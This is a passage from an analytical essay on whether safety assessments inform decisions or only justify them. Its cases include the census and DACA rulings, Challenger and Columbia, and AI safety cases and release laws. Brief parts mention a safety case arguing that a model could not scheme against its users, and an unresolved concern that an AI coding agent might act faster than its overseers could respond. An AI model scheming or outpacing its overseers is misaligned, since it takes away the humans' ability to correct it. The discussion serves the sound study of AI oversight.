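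According to the Federalist Society, Justice Kavanaugh thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memo, which he believed explained the decision reasonably. Nielsen was the official in charge, not a lawyer looking for arguments. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends the majority, though Eidelson had co-written a brief for some of the programme's supporters. The rule excludes some honest explanations, but an official who wants to rely on new reasons has to make a new decision and take responsibility for it, and people can respond to those reasons before a court rules.

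### The census question

An agency can also give a false reason when it makes a decision, which the *Chenery* rule alone would not catch. In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He wrote that the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. His memo looked like a careful assessment, in which he considered three options from the Census Bureau, combined two of them, and weighed the risk that fewer people would respond.

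In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross supported his decision to add a citizenship question to the census, but that his stated reason for it "seems to have been contrived". A different majority reached each finding, with Chief Justice Roberts in both.

The evidence against the stated reason was mostly about dates and who had approached whom. Ross began working towards the question a week after taking office in 2017, and there was no sign that he was thinking about voting rights at the time. His policy director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office at the Department of Justice, and only then turned to the Justice Department's civil rights staff and the voting rights argument. The Justice Department also seemed more interested in helping Ross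 than in getting the data, and declined to discuss other ways of getting it. It is as if the product director in the earlier example had chosen a full launch in January, asked several customers to request one, and then reported that she was responding to demand.

The judges accepted that a new secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, look for support from other agencies, and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. They also accepted that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. But Ross had given only one reason, and it could not adequately explain his decision.

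No one could have discovered this from the March memo alone. The government first gave the court an official record that included the Justice Department's request. It then added a memo in which Ross admitted that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The challengers used that admission to obtain further documents. Judges normally look beyond the official record only if there is a strong showing of bad faith, so Ross's department might have succeeded if it had disclosed less.

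### After a court sends a decision back

A court that rejects an assessment or a reason usually returns the matter to the agency, which may then write a better defence of the same decision. After *Chenery*, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result again, this time relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947.

NOAA's new assessment of the whale hunt also repeated its earlier finding of no significant impact. It compared four options, including no hunt, but stated its aim as accommodating the tribe's whaling rights as fully as possible without threatening the whale population. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected this assessment too, in December 2002, because it did not adequately establish the effect on local whales or the precedent for hunting elsewhere.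 Officials had themselves raised the possibility in their 1995 internal report that other tribes would want to hunt. The second ruling lends some support to the majority's earlier suspicion of bias, but it also suggests that Kleinfeld was right to want judges to examine the content.

Delay sometimes had more effect than the demand for better reasons. The government ran out of time to defend the citizenship question before it had to print the census forms, so the 2020 census went ahead without the question. The programme for people who had arrived as children also outlasted the administration that had tried to end it. These are prominent cases, so they don't show how often agencies change course after losing in court.

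None of these rules binds a private company merely because it has published a safety document. If the AI company in the earlier example were a federal agency under similar rules, neither the product director's preference for a full launch nor an engineer's email calling the launch a done deal would be unlawful. But a February contract that promised customers full access in May, whatever the safety tests showed, would probably be unlawful. The company could avoid the problem by making the contract conditional on the test results. The condition might be a formality, but it would let the company cancel the launch without breaking its promise.

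## How to tell whether a document informed a decision

A reader can apply a counterfactual test by asking whether any result the document could have contained would have changed the decision. She can do this without the contracts and emails that a court can order an agency to hand over. Someone reading an AI company's system card, for example, usually has only the published text, a few dates and perhaps a newspaper report.

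### What a test result is worth

Decision theorists measure this as the value of information. Suppose somebody has to choose an act *a*, such as launching a model or holding it back, and can see a test result *x* first. If U is how good the outcome is for her, the test is worth

E[max U given *x*] − max E[U].

The term after the minus sign is what she can expect if she picks the best act using only what she already knows. The term before it is what she can expect if she waits for the result and then picks the best act, averaged over the possible results. If she would pick the same act after every result, the terms are equal and the test is worth nothing to her.

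In the earlier example, 80 of 100 models are safe, and an honest assessment clears 76 safe models and 4 unsafe ones. Suppose the company gains 10 from launching a safe model, loses 30 from launching an unsafe one, and gets nothing if it holds a model back. Without the assessment, it would launch every model, because the average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. With the assessment, it launches the 80 models that pass, for an average gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. It holds back the other 20, because launching them would bring an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22. The average over all 100 models is then 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the assessment is worth 6.4 − 2 = 4.4 per model.

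Now suppose that other people suffer most of the harm from an unsafe model, and the company loses only 2. Launching a model that failed the assessment is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 to the company, which is still better than holding it back. The company therefore launches every model, and the assessment is worth nothing to it, although the testers are as accurate as before. A regulator who counted the harm to everybody would still value the assessment at 4.4. A document that is useless to the company that commissioned it can therefore still help someone else who has the power to stop the launch.

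Health researchers use the same reasoning to decide which studies to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* considers a policy that a government should adopt if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes. If the true figure might be anywhere from 700 to 1,100, a study could narrow the range, but the government would adopt the policy anyway. According to the guide, information has value only if it "changes the decision".

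The formula assumes that the decision-maker reads the result correctly and acts on it. A test has no value to a product director who would explain away any bad result, even if it would be worth a lot to someone who read it fairly.

### Tests that could not have found the problem

A result can also fail to matter because the test would have come out well regardless. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems can support. The term applies only when people carried out a specific activity and believed it could teach them something about safety, but it could not change what the organisation believed. A good test that confirms what everyone expected is not probatively blind, because a different result would have changed their minds.

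Their examples include the batteries in Boeing's 787, two of which failed dangerously in January 2013. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either. Batteries with and without these flaws would have produced the same scan, so the scans could not have given anyone a reason to reject a battery for them.

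GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The contractor Thales relied on this in its risk analysis, Boeing reviewed the analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The final estimate was less than one cell venting smoke in ten billion flight hours. Both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been about 1 in 190,000.

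Probative blindness differs from post-hoc justification because the people in charge may have sincerely been waiting for the result. Rae and Alexander also distinguish it from cases in which an assessment alerts people to a danger but they fail to act. A reader of a safety document therefore has to ask whether the tests could have produced a bad result, and whether managers would have acted on one.

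An assessment can make a decision worse by making people forget what they knew, although in theory free information cannot do this, because the decision maker can always ignore it. In February 2009, industry representatives warned Australian officials planning a home insulation scheme that installers had died in New Zealand while fitting foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, and the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died on projects under the scheme between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted while fitting foil.

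### What to look for

Outsiders can seldom rerun a decision with different findings, so they need indirect evidence. Habli and colleagues recommend that researchers define rival theories of how safety cases work, including unflattering ones, and see which best fits their observations. The same approach works for a single document, where the rival theories are that it informed the decision or that it justified the decision afterwards. An observation is useful only if it is more likely under one theory than the other.

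| What to look for | Expected on the informing account | Expected on the justifying account |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Assessors start before the organisation makes a costly commitment | Assessors start after it has announced a date or signed a contract |
| Pass marks | Staff set them before they see the results | Staff set or relax them afterwards |
| Design changes | Engineers can trace some changes to particular findings | Findings lead to new wording or promises of later work |
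| Unwelcome results | The report includes some that made the project slower or more expensive | The report includes only small problems that engineers have already fixed |
| Scrutiny | Reviewers check good and bad results equally hard | Reviewers mainly dispute the bad ones |
| Rejected options | Writers compare the choice with an option that somebody seriously wanted | Writers offer no alternative, or an obviously bad one |
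| Power to refuse | Somebody who can stop the project sees the findings in time | Only people who want the project have to approve it |

Whether a document could have informed a decision depends on whether the work behind it was done before the organisation committed to that decision, not on when the document was published. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a laboratory tested the cement for the rig's well four times. The last test finished after the crew had pumped the cement into the well, so it could not have affected the decision to pump it, however honest the testers were.

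Pass marks are easier to check if the company publishes them in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises AI developers and policymakers to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before anyone builds it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results, would have evaluators state which outcomes would lead to action, such as cancelling a release or redesigning the model. Readers could later check whether the company took that action. But even a pass mark set in advance shows little if it was so lax that nobody expected the model to miss it.

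Design changes are better evidence, especially expensive ones, but their absence can have several explanations. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation is valuable only if a repair depends on it, and examines a company whose evaluators reported findings every fortnight. The company updated the working system three times in five months. The records would look the same whether its engineers were too busy to act on most of the findings, they saved up their repairs and released them in batches, or managers ignored the evaluators.

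It would also be unfair to expect every test to decide a launch. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of a test of one debugging task, which may help developers improve a coding agent without being important enough to block its release. Other tests check for rare but damaging failures that should block a release even if average quality has improved. A test should therefore be judged by whether it affected the decision it was meant for. A company that calls all its tests informative should be able to name at least one that could have stopped the launch.

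### Bad results that people explain away

Uneven scrutiny may be the most revealing sign, because people often leave traces of it unintentionally. The first three tests of the Deepwater Horizon cement showed that it was unstable, and staff blamed the tests. The crew then checked the finished seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failure, but they attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before and tested a different pipe. They accepted the steady low pressure there as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

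Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it comes out well "double dipping". A competent engineer will sometimes be right to repeat a faulty test, but only if she would also have repeated it had the result been favourable.

Organisations can also accept bad analysis if they welcome its conclusion. In a briefing before a space shuttle flight in 2002, NASA staff put the chance of losing foam from one part of the fuel tank at 1 per cent. They had left out several known losses and treated flights with no record of the foam as flights with no loss. Investigators later put the chance at about 10 per cent. A piece from the same place fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia on its next flight. The analysts who assessed that damage used a software tool that predicted a dangerous result, but they discounted the prediction because they believed the tool overestimated the danger.

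### Boswell's indicators

Christina Boswell, who studies immigration policy, developed a similar set of signs for government research. In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), she distinguishes three uses of expert knowledge. An instrumental use improves what an organisation does. A legitimising use shows that the organisation is competent to act. A substantiating use supports its side in a particular dispute. Ceremonial justification is closest to the legitimising use, and a report commissioned to defend a chosen launch plan is closest to the substantiating one.

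| Indicator | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the research covers | What the organisation needs to know to perform better | Topics only loosely related to its goals | The points in dispute |
| Interest from decision makers | They follow the research closely and use it | They have little contact with the researchers | They have some contact and use what supports them |
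| Publicity | The organisation doesn't mind whether anyone notices | It publicises the research widely | It shows selected findings to the people it has to persuade |

Boswell applied these indicators to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research to improve its immigration policies. The network finished a study of asylum reception after the relevant law was in force, and expected to finish another, on migrants who return home voluntarily, months after ministers had discussed the subject. Outside the team that ran the network, few of the department's staff knew about its studies. The Commission also paid for glossy brochures and sent them to members of the European Parliament.

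This looks mostly like legitimation, as Boswell concluded, but officials' use of the network changed over time. From about 2004, they chose narrower topics and timed some studies to precede decisions. Senior managers also saw that studies of sensitive subjects might get governments used to discussing them. Boswell had picked a department that she expected to use research symbolically, and she offers the case as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

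The publicity indicator works less well for AI companies because their own policies, and increasingly the law, require them to publish safety reports. Even a company that used its report only to make decisions would have to post it online. Decision makers' interest in the report is a better guide. If the product director first opened it after the launch, reading it did not inform her choice, although a colleague might have told her the main findings earlier.

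### A long run of approvals

A committee that has never refused a proposal is a reason to suspect that it approves everything, but how strong a reason depends on how often a real review would refuse one. A committee that approves everything is certain to approve 20 proposals in a row. If a real review would stop 15 per cent of proposals, and the proposals are independent of one another, the chance of 20 straight approvals is 0.85^20, or about 4 per cent. If it would stop only 5 per cent, the chance is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent.

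Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a working review and a rubber stamp are equally likely. After 20 straight approvals, she should be about 96 per cent sure of the rubber stamp if a working review would have stopped 15 per cent of proposals, but only 74 per cent sure if it would have stopped 5 per cent. At the 5 per cent rate, it would take 59 straight approvals before a working review had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing the run, and few AI companies have released that many major models.

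The inference gets weaker still if people fix problems before the review. Suppose 15 per cent of projects start with a fault that the committee would refuse, and engineers who know this repair nine in ten of those faults in advance. The committee would then stop only 1.5 per cent of proposals, and it would have a 74 per cent chance of approving 20 in a row. Even if it approved all 20, it would have a large effect on safety.

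Teams may also withdraw weak proposals or delay them until they are ready. An outsider trying to tell such a committee from a rubber stamp needs the drafts, the withdrawn proposals and the list of repairs, and needs to know whether engineers made those repairs because they expected the review. Successive proposals are also rarely independent, so approvals of twenty nearly identical versions of a product are closer to one approval than to twenty.

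### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next day's launch of Challenger. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would harden in the cold and seal too slowly. NASA launched anyway, a joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the evening before the launch in detail.

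The official paperwork was already complete. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January. The certificates and reviews for the flight came to several inches of paper, and none of it mentioned the O-ring problem. The previous July, NASA had imposed a formal launch constraint because of O-ring damage, but Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, had waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know the constraint existed.

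At about 8:45 pm Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers began presenting charts to NASA by telephone. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. The charts therefore passed the counterfactual test, because NASA would probably have postponed the launch if Thiokol had kept to its recommendation.

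Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they needed a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm, Kilminster returned to the call and read from a notepad, giving reasons for launching.

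Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. The commission's chronology puts the fax at about 11:45 pm and McDonald, who was waiting at the machine, noted 11:27, but both times are after Thiokol had given NASA its answer.

That order alone does not discredit the fax, which could have been an honest record of what the managers had just concluded. The treatment of temperature limits is stronger evidence. Mulloy reasonably objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. But another NASA manager had challenged the 53°F limit because the boosters were qualified down to 40°F, and NASA then accepted a launch at 26°F. Mulloy explained that the 40°F limit applied only to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald thought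 this was ridiculous, because so much propellant hardly cools during a cold night. The fax did not specify any temperature, so nobody could have checked the weather against it. McDonald recorded his surprise at this omission in notes that the commission published.

NASA also held the case against launching to a higher standard. Its staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, which he couldn't do, and pointed out that hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. He replied that there had been much less soot on that flight. When Thiokol reversed itself, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the call spoke up. Lund testified that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", the reverse of what Thiokol normally had to prove.

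The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not. If the managers really required such proof, nothing the engineers could have found would have changed the decision. Under the formula, the engineers' evidence then had no value to these managers, even though the managers could still have stopped the launch.

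The managers partly disclosed the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reports that Kilminster acknowledged in the signed form that cold could impair the seals, but asserted that backup seals should prevent a dangerous leak. A Thiokol official told the newspaper that 15 engineers had remained opposed. McDonald had suggested waiting until the afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F. NASA staff told him they had already rejected that because of conditions at an emergency landing site, so they had at least considered an alternative.

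At about 5 am, NASA managers told William Lucas, the director of the centre in charge of the boosters, that the matter had been resolved, and showed him the fax. He testified that this was why he did not pass the concern on to the officials above those managers, although he was not formally part of the launch decision. He also said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The fax defended a decision that Thiokol's managers had already made, but Lucas took it as an assessment.

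The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. But Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering, and Mason said it had reminded them of tests in which O-rings sealed even with large pieces cut out. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider, though McDonald testified that it had. The managers may have believed their reasons, but they arrived at them after NASA had rejected the opposite answer, and they did not ask the engineers who understood the joint best whether those reasons were sound.

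### Where the signs mislead

Many documents inform one person and only reassure another. The analysts who assessed the damage to Columbia were worried and unsure of their findings. Most of that uncertainty disappeared as the analysis passed up to the mission's managers, who took the analysis as confirmation that the damage was unimportant. So there may be no single answer to whether a document "informed the decision", and it is better to ask whose decision and which part of it.

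Records can also be misleading. After the Australian insulation deaths, an industry representative told the inquiry that an official had discouraged discussion of safety at a meeting, but the minutes did not reflect this. Someone may have misremembered, or the minute-taker may have played down a disagreement. On 13 February 1986, more than two weeks after the Challenger accident, McDonald signed his typed notes on the launch. He later added a scrap of paper that he had written on during the call and found in his suit pocket. The scrap is better evidence of what he heard than the typed notes.

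A finished report leaves out abandoned drafts, and judges have warned that people who expect outsiders to read their emails may put less in them. A tidy file could therefore come from an organised, cautious or dishonest team. The best evidence is usually something people wrote for another purpose, such as a repair order, a booking or a message asking why a test failed.

Most of the accidents described here are well documented because they were disasters. Rae and Alexander chose four serious failures and worked backwards from them, and they stress that people can recognise the signs of probative blindness only in hindsight. They suspect that the conditions behind it are common in organisations that have had no accident, where everyone may occasionally explain away a bad test. Nobody has measured how often safety work leads to significant design changes when nothing goes wrong, so it is hard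 to say how few changes should worry a reader.

Finally, companies can learn what outsiders look for and supply it. Suppose 90 per cent of companies that base decisions on the evidence report an unwelcome result, compared with 30 per cent of companies that don't. An unwelcome result in a report then triples the odds that the company bases its decisions on the evidence. If 80 per cent of the other companies start including one, an unwelcome result raises the odds by only an eighth. Companies can just as easily add a weak alternative to the options they say they considered, or set a pass mark that every model will meet. It is much harder to fake a redesign that costs six months of sales or a cancelled launch, such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

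## Arrangements meant to make safety documents affect decisions

Engineers and legislators have devised several ways to give safety documents more influence over decisions. Some govern how people write them, while others test the decision-maker, bring in outsiders or set legal deadlines. An organisation that adopts one of these can still go wrong elsewhere. For example, a well-argued safety case won't stop a director who has already promised customers a launch date.

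### Challenging each claim before developing the next

Engineers usually finish a safety case before anyone looks for objections to it, and they leave that search to reviewers. Hawkins thinks this encourages the writers to see only the favourable side and to describe the design they already have. His method keeps Kelly's six steps but requires the writers to look for objections to each level of the argument before they develop the next.

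The method has six stages. In the first four, the writers develop one level of the argument, look for challenges to it, choose a response to each challenge, and carry out the responses. They repeat these four until evidence supports every claim. In the fifth stage, people other than the writers review the case, possibly several times while work on it continues. In the sixth, the organisation watches for new evidence and updates the case for as long as the system is in use.

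In the insulin pump example, the first level consists of the claim that the pump is adequately safe and one claim for each of the three hazards in the makers' log. Hawkins raises five challenges before going further.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | Argue that qualified engineers wrote the document and others checked it |
| Users may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
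| Hospital staff may use the pump in ways the makers didn't plan for | Show that staff have training and that independent auditors check how they use the pump |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Argue that the search for hazards was thorough, and give users a way to report new ones |
| Experience with infusion pumps shows that their materials can cause allergic reactions, which the log omits | Add the hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument |

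The allergy challenge is the method's best result here. An engineer who went straight from the top claim to the bench test for low blood sugar would have missed the allergy hazard, and manufacturers who learn of it early can still choose another material.

Yet none of the five responses changes the pump. Changing the system is one option on Hawkins's list, but the writers can also rebut a challenge, give reasons for more confidence, rely on how people will operate the system, or monitor it. A team short of time will be tempted by the options that leave the design alone. Some of the evidence also arrives late, because training records and audit reports don't exist until hospitals are using the pump.

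The writers decide which challenges are significant, and at some levels they may legitimately find none. A team that only wants a document can therefore raise a few objections it knows how to answer. Hawkins recommends recording every challenge and response, which gives a reviewer some protection. The reviewer could check, for example, whether anyone had asked what happens when a patient changes the battery.

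The only evidence for the method is this simplified pump example. Hawkins leaves testing by independent developers on complex systems to later work.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation, in which an engineer starts by listing every reason she can think of to doubt that the system is safe, rather than by arguing that it is safe. She then tries to eliminate each doubt. If she tends to find support for whatever she sets out to argue, that tendency helps her find faults.

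BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared safety cases for the system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and that each satisfied the auditors. When it used eliminative argumentation for its 2018 certification, it found more than twenty problems that it had previously missed. It fixed some at once. For the others, it sent thirteen formal requests to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland, in which it admitted a failure to meet the road-vehicle safety standard and set out a plan to correct it.

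Much of the improvement came from rewording questions. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit a code change for review. In earlier years, the writers had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and a random audit supported their answer. In 2018 the writers asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when they had not followed it. Some programmers said that colleagues didn't always repeat the check after revising their code. This had worried them for some time, but hadn't seemed serious enough to report.

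The engineers also found that a bulletin warning customers about bugs sometimes went out late, and that one of their tests didn't represent the random errors that occur in real use. QNX began tracking the bulletin in its quarterly management review and took steps to make the test more realistic.

This is better evidence than most methods of writing safety cases have, because earlier teams had examined the same product six times without finding these faults. But it is the company's own account of one product. Any new method might have found faults because people were looking afresh, and a company that volunteers to use this method probably wants to know about its faults. The findings led to repairs, but Hobbs gives no example of a finding that delayed the certificate, so they may not have affected the decision to certify.

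He also concedes that the method may not suit a company trying to push an inadequate product through certification. The company could list mild doubts, such as whether its training records are complete, and then produce the records. QNX's engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised. One would expect that if the product was good, but also if the doubts were mild, so the doubts they could not eliminate are more informative.

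### Defeaters and a trial at an imaginary company

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes searching for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) a standard part of judging a safety case. Assessors ask whether the evidence and reasoning support the top claim, whether the case survives a deliberate attempt to defeat it, and how much doubt remains.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add questions aimed at what they call pathological coherence. They point out that post-hoc rationalisations can be highly coherent because people can leave out whatever doesn't fit. An assessor should therefore ask whether the writers have excluded awkward facts or played down the views of dissenting experts. The assessor should also ask whether the writers admit a doubt in one place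 but ignore it in the conclusion, and whether the argument works only because they defined the system narrowly.

They tried the approach on RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write software for the robots. Four people spent 12 weeks playing the company's safety experts and decision makers, with support from a research leader and the method's developer.

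They hoped to reuse a real safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming against its users. It didn't transfer well, because the argument relied partly on Google's oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't get. Its reviewers also interpreted "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

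The team wrote a new case that relied mainly on controls, such as checks on the agent's code and physical safeguards on the robots. The case listed 18 defeaters and left 17 unresolved. One unresolved defeater was that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. Another was that nobody had worked out where the safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from. The team then stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and asked whether to invest in the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need.

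The analysis changed the decision, as the informing account requires. But RobotCorp had no customers waiting and no bonuses that depended on a launch, so the team lost nothing by pulling back. At a real company, each round of investment would also make the agent harder to abandon.

The trial also shows how easily people can fail to give a good question a useful answer. Under the heading "pathological coherence", the team wrote that it had found none. Yet it had kept Google DeepMind's argument in the case as supporting evidence, although it had elsewhere called that argument flawed. The team noticed the inconsistency under another heading and planned to remove the argument.

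### Testing the person who decides

Challenging a safety case doesn't help a decision maker who doesn't read it. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that the decision maker write a personal understanding statement, claiming to understand the case well enough to decide and giving evidence of that understanding. They worry that a finished safety case has become weaker evidence that anybody understands the system, because of pressure to release quickly and AI tools that write plausible documents.

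The decision-maker's statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why she faces that decision rather than another. She can take parts of the analysis on trust if she explains why that trust is justified. She also lists what she doesn't understand and, for each gap, whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she has to close the gap, find good grounds for relying on somebody else, or decline to make the decision.

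Some of the proposed tests resemble an oral exam. An expert plants errors in the safety case for the person being tested to find, or changes one fact and asks them to write down the consequences before they see the answer. The person might also explain the case to a colleague, who must then be able to restate it.

In one test, the decision-maker has to identify which claims in the safety document matter to her decision and which could be removed without changing it. This comes very close to asking whether the document informs the decision. If the product director in the earlier example would still choose a full launch without the claim that the misuse filters work, the filter tests are not informing that choice. In another test, the decision-maker has to say what evidence would change her recommendation in either direction, and she passes only if her conditions are concrete and measurable.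 Colleagues could hold her to those conditions if she stated them before the results came in.

A director who sees the purpose of these questions can name the filters as crucial. A person can also understand a case without being willing to act on it, as Robert Lund's reversal before the Challenger launch showed.

Who judges the answers also matters, because a group that wants the project to go ahead is likely to be generous. In the plan for RobotCorp, the project group would judge the director's answer about removable claims by consensus, and decision makers would mark some of their other answers themselves.

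The trial provides a little evidence that the exercise is useful. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case. One member did not understand at all how the team had arrived at the 1 in 10,000 target, or what a delay would cost, and recorded that the decision depended on both.

In a second trial, the team sketched how the method would apply to the question of whether governments should sign a treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. They used the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that such AI would cause human extinction if built with current techniques. The team noticed that the book argues for the danger much more fully than it argues that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments should sign one now. The trial showed that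 the method can organise a very uncertain argument, but no government was using it to make a decision.

Barrett and colleagues devised the tests of understanding but did not try them out, so it is unknown whether an executive who failed one would postpone a launch or just receive better coaching before retaking it.

### Fixing the threshold and the test

Setting a pass mark before a test targets the stage at which the product director revised her weights, and leaves less room to interpret an ambiguous score generously. The experiment DeKay describes is evidence for the second effect, but does not show that companies will keep to their pass marks when a release is near.

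The company also has to set the number of prompts and test runs in advance, because these affect the chance of passing even when the pass mark stays the same. Suppose a misuse filter may fail on at most 2 per cent of harmful prompts, and its true failure rate is 4 per cent. If the testers try 50 prompts and allow one failure, the filter has a 40 per cent chance of passing. If they run that test twice and keep the better result, the chance rises to 64 per cent. If they instead run a single test with 500 prompts and allow ten failures, the chance is about 1 per cent.

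A threshold also works only for dangers that somebody thought to list. Anthropic's policy, for example, would not have required the company to hold back Mythos Preview. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

### Outside reviewers

An independent reviewer, unlike the launch team, has no stake in the answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited firms check an AI system's safety case before anyone approves the system for critical uses. The reviewers would verify that the evidence is authentic and that the case is complete and consistent. This is only a design, but it would place the review at a point when someone can still refuse approval.

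QNX's history suggests some caution about what outside approval proves. Its earlier safety cases all satisfied auditors, and Hobbs says audits could have found the faults he describes but didn't. An auditor who asks whether programmers follow a rule will get the same answer QNX's own staff got.

Customers could be demanding reviewers of safety documents, because some need them for their own decisions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a safety case with each model, stating the conditions under which its claims hold, as makers of safety-critical components do in other industries. A robot maker would have to read the model's safety case closely to write its own, and could buy another model if the case wasn't good enough. However, the developer could attach so many conditions that the customer ends up responsible for everything.

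Reviewers also depend on what a company's staff are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and that the company objected to how it was done. The three also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

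The public accounts don't show who is right. A company has good reasons to protect some information, even from reviewers it has invited. But reviewers often learn of a weakness because an employee mentions something that isn't in the file. Whatever the real reason for these dismissals, employees who don't know which remarks could get them fired may say only what is in the approved documents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives limited protection to employees of AI developers. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the danger, but the bill does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

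### What the law requires before a release

Legislators have mostly regulated when companies must publish their assessments, and have said much less about when companies must make them.

| Rule | Main requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Before release or at the same time |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish similar summaries | Before release or at the same time |
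| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish similar summaries and hire an independent auditor | Summaries before release, audits once a year |
| European Union's code of practice, voluntary | Give regulators a report on the model and its risks | Before the model goes on the market, though the full version may follow within 15 working days |
| White House accord, voluntary | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026, whatever the company is releasing |

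In California and New York, developers of the largest models must publish risk assessments if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The amended text of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, sets the same deadline as California's law, "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. A system card is enough if it contains the required summaries. Publishing a card as late as GPT-4o's would break either law if the model were large enough to be covered. A company can comply by publishing the card at the same time as the model, but then nobody outside the company can use the card to influence the release.

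Companies may also be able to use the definition of a release to avoid some requirements. Both laws exclude access that a developer gives third parties mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that calls a public launch "experimental" might try to rely on this exception, though a court could well disagree.

One provision does apply to the decision itself. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they review risk assessments "as part of the decision" to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also follow the framework, so a company that has written that a panel examines every test result before a launch breaks the law if it skips the panel. Vaguer wording commits the company to less. New York requires somewhat more precision than California, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles these matters,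 while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

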